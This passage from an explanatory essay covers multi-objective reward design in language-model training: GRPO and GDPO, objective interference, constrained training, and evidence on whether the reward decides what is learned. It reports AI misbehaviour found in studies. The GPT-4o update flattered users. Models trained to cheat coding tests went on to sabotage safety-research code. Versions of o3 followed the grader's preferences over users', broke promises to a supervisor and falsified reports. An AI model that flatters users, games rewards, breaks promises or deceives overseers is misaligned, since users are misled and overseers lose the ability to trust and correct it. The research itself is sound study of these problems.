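A developer who knows the criteria can keep a separate reward for each of them, but will usually add the rewards up before training. A popular algorithm for the next step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. As Song (2026) explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, it samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The signal for each answer is its advantage:

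advantage = (answer's total − group's average) / standard deviation of the group's totals

*GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, shows that this formula can produce the same advantages from different reward totals. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for having the right format, and the model samples two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. The answer that meets both objectives therefore gets the same signal as the one that meets only one.

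GRPO still favours the better answer in both groups, but it loses the size of the difference, which matters because the model learns from many prompts at once. A single reward that could be 0, 1 or 2 would cause the same problem.

The sum also hides which reward an answer earned. A correct but badly formatted answer scores (1, 0) and a wrong but well-formatted one scores (0, 1), so both total 1. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training models to describe images, proves that GRPO gives any two answers with the same total the same advantage, if the rest of the group is the same. That is correct if the weights express what the developer wants, since the two answers are then equally good. If the weights are guesses, GRPO treats the wrong answer as equal to the correct one because of those guesses.

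Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before adding up the results, with optional weights. It then rescales the sums across all the prompts in the batch. For totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 to one advantage and +0.71 to the other, so the advantages before rescaling are −1.41 and +1.41. For totals of 0 and 1, they remain −0.71 and +0.71.

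GDPO does not always separate (1, 0) from (0, 1). In a group of just those two answers, the normalised rewards cancel and both advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues give a group of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) as a case where GDPO finds a difference, but with equal weights the rewards cancel there too. They cancel whenever every answer earns exactly one of the two points. If one answer earns nothing, GDPO does find a difference:

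| Answer (correct, format) | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| (0, 0) | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation gives extra weight to whichever reward varies less within the group. In this group, only one answer has the right format while two are correct, so the wrong but well-formatted answer now gets the strongest signal. The relative weight of correctness and format therefore changes from prompt to prompt, depending on which answers the model sampled.

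GDPO did well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
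| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives for all three models, although both methods shortened answers at some loss of accuracy. The two methods were closer on four other maths tests, where GRPO was more accurate in 4 of the 12 comparisons, each time by less than a percentage point.

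A simpler fix would be to skip the division by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model learning to call software tools. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 29.3%, against 30.2% for GRPO and 32.8% for GDPO. But none of the answers had the right format, compared with 76.3% for GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO.

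### When changing a weight changes little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether lowering a reward's weight weakens its effect on the model's behaviour. In the maths task, brevity was easier to learn than correctness. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell at first. With the 7B model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

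Arithmetic may explain part of this. If the weight on length is w, running over the limit is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct result by more than w. With a weight of 0.5, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time within the limit would have to solve it more than 60% of the time beyond the limit. If few problems gain that much from extra length, all weights from 0.5 to 1 lead to similar behaviour, just as the hospital robot went through the lobby at every bump penalty from 2 to 9.

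The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time when it stays within the length limit and 40% of the time when it exceeds it, and the weight on length is 0.5. Under the ordinary sum, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for staying within the limit and 0.4 for exceeding it. Under the new rule, the average reward for staying within the limit falls to 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so exceeding it gives the higher reward.

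With both weights at 1, this rule raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The rule relaxed the length limit more than any reduction in the length reward's weight had without it. With the rule in place, each cut in that weight relaxed the limit further, in steady steps.

### Training on several objectives can make one worse

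In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied cases where training on a merged score improves some objectives and worsens others. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. The model ended at 35.9% accuracy when trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards, compared with 53.5% when trained on the accuracy reward alone. Training can be unstable even with one objective, but accuracy fell 14.1 percentage points from its peak with all three rewards and only 5.9 points with the accuracy reward alone, so most of the decline came from the added objectives.

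They explain such declines with a formula based on covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For a small training step,

change in an objective ≈ step size × covariance of its reward with the total

Suppose a model writes a careful answer half the time and a brief one the other half.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Total |
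|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Brief | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

In this example, long answers have an accuracy of 0.9 and a total reward of 1.1, while brief answers have an accuracy of 0.5 and a total reward of 1.4. The model starts by giving each kind half the time. The covariance of accuracy with total reward is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) × (1.1 − 1.4) = −0.03, so one training step of size 1 should lower average accuracy by about 0.03. That step raises the chance of a brief answer from 50% to 57%, and average accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.67. After ten steps, the model writes briefly 95% of the time and its accuracy is 0.52, although its average total reward has risen throughout.

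The formula explains only some of Lu and Jiang's results. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts, and it fell slightly by the end. But in the maths runs, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts and still fell from about 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang point out that the formula covers a single step and cannot predict where a long run will end. They suggest that some models can get stuck on answers that score well on the easy objectives, though this remains a hypothesis.

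Changing how the rewards were merged did not reliably prevent the problem. Lu and Jiang compared their own method with nine existing ones, including a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation and several that rebalance the objectives during training. Accuracy declined by their criterion in 19 of the 30 maths runs on three models, and no other objective declined in any run. The two Qwen2.5 models accounted for 18 of the 19 declines. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum caused a decline, and most of the other methods improved accuracy, brevity and clarity together, so these objectives need not conflict in this task.

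The worst case was news summarization, where the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 during training. The score for faithfulness to the article rose, because a four-token summary can contain few mistakes, but the score for coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried on the maths task, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so COVER worked partly by changing the relative weights of accuracy and brevity. It did not improve the news summaries.

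Ye and colleagues found similar trade-offs between published image-captioning models. CapRL, a model trained to write captions that help answer questions about an image, scored 12.6 points higher than its base model on a test of that ability. But its captions grew from 131 to 403 tokens, and it lost 16.6 points on a test that compares captions by overall preference. Ye and colleagues instead combined rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing, using a version of GDPO. Their model gained 30.2 points on the preference test but only 5.0 on the question test, so CapRL was still better for answering questions.

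### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, and their "relative weighting" shapes the models' behaviour. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

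Adding a new reward can change which reply scores highest, even if the old rewards stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the existing rewards and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.4, the honest reply wins by 1.00 to 0.96. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.10.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the change. Its automated evaluations looked good, and trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the new reward, so it was a poor way to find out that those ratings were the problem.

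The GPT‑4o case is good evidence that adding a reward can upset a balance nobody was measuring. It is weaker evidence that a small change was enough, because OpenAI did not publish the weights and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and called its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would change the trade-off between the rewards, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click.

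### Better at maths, worse at following instructions

Xu's example of an incomplete reward uses tests from *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 420 prompts, each a maths problem with one to three extra instructions, such as to answer in Chinese or to use no commas. A program checks whether an answer follows these instructions. After the training already described, Qwen2.5-7B was correct more often but followed the instructions less often. Fu, Gu and colleagues also tried adding a small reward for format. Correctness in the table is an average over several maths tests.

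| Training | Correct | Obeyed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.59% | 15.95% |
| Reward for correct results | 28.39% | 10.48% |
| The same, plus 0.1 for format | 24.80% | 14.52% |

The extra 0.1 went to answers that marked off their reasoning with special tags. Although this small bonus did not depend on the user's instructions, it recovered most of the lost obedience and lowered correctness by 3.6 percentage points. But in the other three models, the same bonus changed obedience by at most 1.4 points, and one model became slightly less obedient. One point is about four prompts, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

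Fu and colleagues also shifted the balance between correctness and obedience without changing the weights. They did this by varying a limit on answer length, a setting that looks like a way to save computing power. They trained a smaller model with a reward for correct results and gave nothing to answers that exceeded the limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model got 28.7% of problems right and obeyed every instruction on about 19% of prompts. With a limit of about 8,000, it got 39.8% of problems right and obeyed every instruction on 14% of prompts.

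The researchers suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the user's instructions and the answer. To test this, they repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Because the trade-off remained when only the text changed, the reward is not its only cause.

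### A small penalty that works as intended

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used a sensitive reward to give users control over how long a model reasons. They added a target to each prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward:

reward = 1 if the result is correct, otherwise 0 − 0.0003 × distance from the target in tokens

The penalty applies whether or not the result is correct. Its weight looks tiny because it is set per token. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by 3,333 lowers the reward as much as a wrong result does.

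After 700 training steps, the model's answers to maths problems missed the target length by about 3% on average. On subjects outside its training, they missed it by 20% to 40%. Accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower than that of a comparable model trained without length targets.

Xu treats the length penalty as a way to break ties between correct solutions of different lengths. But with a short target, the penalty also sacrifices some correctness for brevity. If the user asks for 500 tokens, writing 2,500 lowers the reward by 0.6, so the extra length is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct result by more than 60 percentage points. Accuracy fell when users asked for less reasoning. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that users can see the target and change it for each question.

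A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as an upper limit. A wrong result earns nothing, and a correct one earns

0.5 + α × (target − length), kept between 0 and 1

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is again 0.0003 and the limit is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. A correct answer slightly over the limit is still better than a wrong one within it. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the comparable model without length targets, and could save tokens on easy problems because it didn't have to fill a quota.

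Other developers have adopted these rewards. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward, followed by about 100 with the upper-limit version, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

The length rewards also seem to have made the models better at following other instructions. Fu and colleagues tested both L1 models and the original model that Aggarwal and Welleck had trained them from. The original followed every instruction on 14.5% of prompts, and both L1 models did so on 19.8%. Without the extra instructions, the L1 models solved 54% and 55% of the problems, against 58% for the original. With the instructions, they solved 43% and 46%, against 36%. Shorter reasoning may have helped, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment with length limits, or training on length targets may have improved instruction-following in general.

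## Whether the reward definition decides what is learned

Premise 5 in the argument about single numbers is that training moves a system towards the policy that scores highest on its reward. If this is wrong, the exchange rates hidden in a reward matter less, because something else determines how the system behaves.

### Turner's objection

The best-known objection is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot can learn this without representing the button, let alone valuing it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, its training has given it no tendency to press the button. Turner therefore sees reward as a tool for shaping an agent's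 habits, and expects that few agents would choose the reward over finishing the task if they could have only one.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for agents that reach red objects.

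Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the optimal policy, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. Turner gives the example of a very pleasurable drug on the other side of the world. An agent that meets the theorems' conditions will eventually travel there to take it. A real agent that never tries the drug gets no reward from it, so training never strengthens a habit of seeking it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* also argues that exploration determines which behaviour the reward function evaluates.

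Much of this is compatible with premise 5, which isn't about what a system values. The hospital robot can learn to use the lobby without having any concept of reward. The objection matters more for behaviour the agent never tries and for situations left out of training. In those cases, a designer who knows which policy ranks highest under the reward still can't tell what the robot will do.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards, without a model of the environment. GRPO is one of these methods. Turner also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen an agent's thinking about reward, and that he had not analysed agents that start as pretrained language models, the kind developers now train with rewards.

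### A coin and a wall

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it usually missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent was correctly rewarded for getting the coin. In the training levels, however, running to the end earned the same reward, so training did not favour going for the coin over simply running to the end. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward, the agent ran past it about a third as often.

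In a related test, an agent trained to find a yellow gem in a maze had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Its reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so something else about the agent or its training must have determined this preference. Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

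### Random rewards that improved a model

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. Shao and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, with several rewards from which it should have learned nothing useful.

| What earned the reward | Gain on the MATH-500 test (percentage points) |
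|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |

The same rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so the gains depended on something Qwen could already do. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing code, which it did not run. Its answers were more often correct when they included code, and the share that did rose from 65% to over 90% even with spurious rewards.

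One proposed explanation for the effect of random rewards is a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches the limit because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) suggests a less flattering explanation, that the Qwen model's training text included the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, the model could complete about half of the questions word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model, but random and incorrect ones did not. The table is therefore good evidence that training can bring out an existing ability almost regardless of the reward, but not that the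 reward doesn't matter when a model has to learn something new.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) found a similar division. A reward for correct results does not depend on how a model words its reasoning, and Koller proves that training on such a reward allows the wording to drift without limit from ordinary language. In experiments, this drift arose on new kinds of reasoning task, where the model could not already produce the required behaviour. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. A developer who wants readable reasoning therefore faces another trade-off that a score for correct answers does not show.

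### How the starting policy settles a tie

A reward can be indifferent between two kinds of behaviour, and training may still end up with only one of them. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, explains why with a toy model published in 2026. The model gives each action a score θ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. An update then changes each score by

step size × probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

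Suppose the robot gets 1 point for a delivery by either route and nothing for getting lost. At first, it delivers through the lobby on 20% of trips, delivers through the service corridor on 10% and gets lost on the other 70%. The average reward is 0.3, so both routes are 0.7 better than average. But the lobby's score rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 times the step size, and the corridor's by only 0.07 times the step size, because the robot uses the corridor half as often. The lobby then becomes more common relative to the corridor, so the ratio between the two increases is even larger in the next update.

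If the steps are small, the robot uses the lobby on 92.5% of trips and the corridor on 6.5% by the time it succeeds on 99% of them. If the corridor had started at 20% and the lobby at 10%, these two percentages would be swapped. Visitors would be bumped far less often, although the reward and the success rate would be the same.

Chance can also decide what is learned. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally good actions started with equal probabilities, and the one that came up more in the first few samples often came to dominate. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced this effect.

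In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, asking the model after each answer what reward the answer should get. The resulting models behaved very differently. One claimed to have feelings, another was a "Party loyalist" and a third wrote strings of hyphenated words. These runs are weak evidence about what happens under a fixed reward, because each model's scoring could change along with its answers. Half of the runs also used a different question to ask for the score.

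The starting policy has less influence on what the model learns when the rewards differ. Geodesic imagines a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. Suppose the model starts with 20% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 79% failures, for an average reward of 0.17. The first update raises the score for honesty by 0.126 times the step size and the score for cheating by 0.008 times, so the model first learns to be honest. Once it reaches 99% honest attempts and 1% cheating, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average and cheating earns much more, so further training slowly moves the model towards cheating.

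In this toy model, small exact updates always eventually reach the highest reward, which supports premise 5. But developers stop training at some point, and a model that started out honest may still be honest then. Geodesic says the toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

Likewise, two models can earn identical training rewards when one completes tasks to help the user and the other does so to score well. In Geodesic's simulations, different starting mixtures of two such motives had the same success rate throughout training. The mixtures behaved differently only in new situations, where the motives led to different actions.

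### The same reward with a different explanation

Developers can also change what a model learns by changing how they describe the task in its prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, trained a model on coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. They then repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

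Researchers call this inoculation prompting. According to Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, the idea is that the model cheats because it is following instructions, so training strengthens instruction-following instead of reward-seeking. Puria warns that nobody can yet predict whether this will happen. Training might instead strengthen reward-seeking but limit it to environments that use such a prompt. Even so, the experiment shows that giving the same reward for the same cheating can have very different effects on behaviour elsewhere.

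### Models that follow the grader

The evidence so far suggests that a designer can predict only some of what a model will learn from the definition of its reward. But some newer experiments suggest that large language models can come to pursue the reward itself, which would make its definition more important.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

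To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies write code in the style their documents attribute to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

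They first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, except with the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of the four evaluations.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The shift was much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear in short Python tasks but mixed in two of the other main evaluations.

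In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's 87% is close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the large effect came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't measure how often the released model broke promises.

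Training that rewards cheating also seems to increase reward-seeking, though by very different amounts in different models. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. On one coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

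*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, but it was a course project on one model and does not refute the o3 result.

The choice of what to reward can also affect behaviour well beyond the training tasks without making a model seek reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on over 80% of the more than 50 outside benchmarks used to test them.

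### Why varied tasks may favour reward-seeking

Turner's remark about a broad range of tasks may explain why a model would learn to follow the grader. Working out what the grader rewards can help with almost every task, while a habit such as turning left in a certain maze helps with only one.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training attempts. On each task, a model uses a habit specific to that task 10% of the time and reasons about the grader 1% of the time, and both work equally well. If we ignore how these probabilities change during training, we can say each attempt strengthens that task's habit by 0.1 units and reasoning about the grader by 0.01 units.

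| Number of tasks | Attempts per task | Strengthening of each habit | Strengthening of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

With two tasks, the habits gain more than reasoning about the grader does. With 100 tasks, reasoning about the grader gains ten times as much as any single habit, even though it starts out a tenth as common. This assumes that practice on one task carries over fully to the others.

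*Physics of RL* studies this effect in a more detailed toy model and finds that enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour traits that work across all of them, such as reward-seeking. The researchers checked the framework in several training set-ups, which makes it stronger evidence than a toy model alone.

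If this is right, Turner's objection applies best to agents trained on one narrow task, such as CoinRun. It is weaker for language models trained on thousands of different tasks, though not all such models will necessarily become reward-seekers.

### How far behaviour follows the definition

The hospital robot's best route changes from the lobby to the corridor when the penalty for a bump rises from 9.9 to 10.1, but its behaviour may change only slowly during training. Suppose the robot starts by using the corridor on 5% of trips and learns by Geodesic's update rule with a step size of 0.1. After 1,000 updates, it uses the corridor on 4% of trips with the lower penalty and 8% with the higher one.

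With a penalty of 10.1, the robot would need about 3,100 updates to use the corridor half the time, compared with about 31 for a penalty of 20. The theory of optimal policies correctly predicts where training ends if it goes on long enough, but training changes the robot's behaviour slowly when the two routes are nearly tied. In this example, behaviour is therefore much less sensitive to the reward than the best policy is.

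Learned behaviour can also be more sensitive. If two routes are tied, a few lucky trips early on can decide which one the robot learns, even when nobody changes the reward. A reward-seeking model may also change its behaviour when only its beliefs about the reward change. The late version of o3 broke its promise 9% or 87% of the time depending on how documents described the grader, without receiving any new reward. Xu's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares the best policies for two actual rewards.

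Premise 5 therefore holds as a tendency. The reward's hidden exchange rates influence behaviour, but so do other choices, including the starting model, the training tasks, the wording of the prompts and the length of training. Designers may not have examined these choices either. If the hospital replaces its robot's starting model but keeps the same reward, the robot may bump into visitors more often.

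## Remedies that keep the objectives apart

A developer who merges helpfulness and safety into one reward has to choose how much weight to give each before seeing what that choice leads to. Other methods keep a separate score for each objective for longer, and let people state a limit or a ranking, or pick from a list of results. GDPO keeps the objectives only partly separate, because it normalises each reward separately but adds the results together before the model learns from them.

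The three chatbots from earlier make these methods easy to compare. Chatbot A answers everything and scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, B refuses everything and scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for safety, and C answers cautiously and scores 4 for both. No weighted sum of these scores ranks C first.

### Learning several policies and choosing one

An agent with a vector reward can learn how its actions affect each objective separately. Training can then produce several policies instead of one, and someone chooses among them by comparing their scores on each objective. Researchers call this multi-policy learning.

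How many policies the agent needs depends on what is known about the person choosing. Hayes and colleagues define a coverage set as one that contains a best policy for every scoring rule the person might have. If the company is sure to use a weighted sum, A and B are enough. If it might use any rule that favours more of each objective, and it won't randomise, the set also needs C. If it will randomise and cares only about averages, A and B are again enough.

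A simple way to build the set is to train an ordinary agent several times with different weights. A weight of 1 on helpfulness produces A, and a weight of 1 on safety produces B. A and B tie at equal weights, so the third run uses those. If it finds nothing with a total above 5, no other weighting can produce anything new, and the search stops after three runs without finding C. Pareto Q-learning would keep C because it compares the vectors directly.

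The company can read a list of three chatbots at a glance. For longer lists, Hayes and colleagues describe a method by Zintgraf and others (2018) that fits a statistical model of the user's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of results. The model can include the assumption that the user always prefers more of each objective, which reduces the number of comparisons needed.

Adjusting a single reward by trial and error can miss better compromises. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a vehicle part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of scoring the two objectives, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first study's.

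Vamplew and colleagues build multi-policy learning into a review-and-adjust cycle for AI systems that are already in use:

1. The system learns the best policies for all the utility functions people might have.
2. Someone, or the system itself, selects the policy that fits the current priorities.
3. The system follows that policy.
4. An overseer reviews the outcome, after an incident or at a regular inspection, and adjusts whatever was at fault.

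Suppose the company releases A, and a user gets instructions for making a poison. If A's scores were accurate and the company had undervalued safety, it can switch to C without retraining. If the system had wrongly estimated A's safety at 5, the system needs more training. If the complaint is instead about privacy, which neither score measures, the company has to add an objective and rebuild the system.

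Some conflicts will arise that nobody planned for. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot is flying straight at the machinery and there is no time for either, the system has to act and report what it did, so that people can review the decision.

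The overseer in this cycle can be a person, another AI or the system itself. A system that reviews its own choices is a much weaker check than a person who can see the scores. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand.

Training a separate language model for every compromise would take a great deal of computation. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches that need less. Ramé and others fine-tune one copy of a model for each objective, then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. Another group trained a single model that takes the user's weights as an input, and tested it on summarisation with three objectives. Both methods let users change the trade-off after training. But if the weights are used in an ordinary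 weighted sum, some compromises may never score best, whatever weights the user chooses.

### Setting a limit

A constrained objective replaces the exchange rate with a limit. Suppose the company wants the most helpful chatbot with a safety score of at least 4. The limit rules out A, and C is more helpful than B, so the company chooses C.

This is easy when the company already has all three chatbots. When it has to train one, the usual method turns the limit into part of the score:

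score = helpfulness + λ × (safety − 4)

The weight λ is called a multiplier. It usually starts at or near zero and changes after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + η × (4 − average safety), or 0 if this is negative

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the chatbot is below the limit and falls while it is above, so the procedure finds the weight once the developer has set the limit.

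Suppose η is 0.03 and each round trains the chatbot until it is the best one for the current λ. At first λ is 0 and A is the best. A is 4 points short of the limit, so λ rises by 0.12 per round. After nine rounds it reaches 1.08, and B overtakes A by 6.48 to 5.68. The next five rounds are:

| λ | Best chatbot | Safety | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | B | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | A | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1.02 | B | 10 | 0.84 |
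| 0.84 | A | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | A | 0 | 1.08 |

These five rounds then repeat forever. Training produces A in three of them and B in the other two, which gives an average of (6, 4), exactly on the safety limit. If the company can randomise, its best option is also to use A in 60% of conversations and B in 40%, which is more helpful on average than C. But the limit then holds only on average, and 60% of conversations have a safety score of 0.

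C never appears in the table. For any fixed λ, the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so C loses for the same reason as before. A company that stops training after a particular round will release either A or B. In practice, small training steps and a penalty for departing from a reference policy can make the swings gentler.

### Limits in language-model training

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, brought this procedure to language models. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes it, one model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold, and adjusts the multiplier as it proceeds.

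Pandit and colleagues object that the multiplier meets the limit only on average over training. To use that guarantee, a developer would have to average the model's parameters over many rounds, which they say is not possible for a large model. They propose a penalty with a fixed weight that applies only when the model breaks the limit. For the chatbots, it would be

score = helpfulness − λ × (4 − safety), with no penalty if safety is 4 or more

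A now scores 10 − 4λ, B scores 0 and C scores 4, so C wins whenever λ is above 1.5. The original formula gave B a bonus of 6λ for being safer than required, and removing that bonus lets C win.

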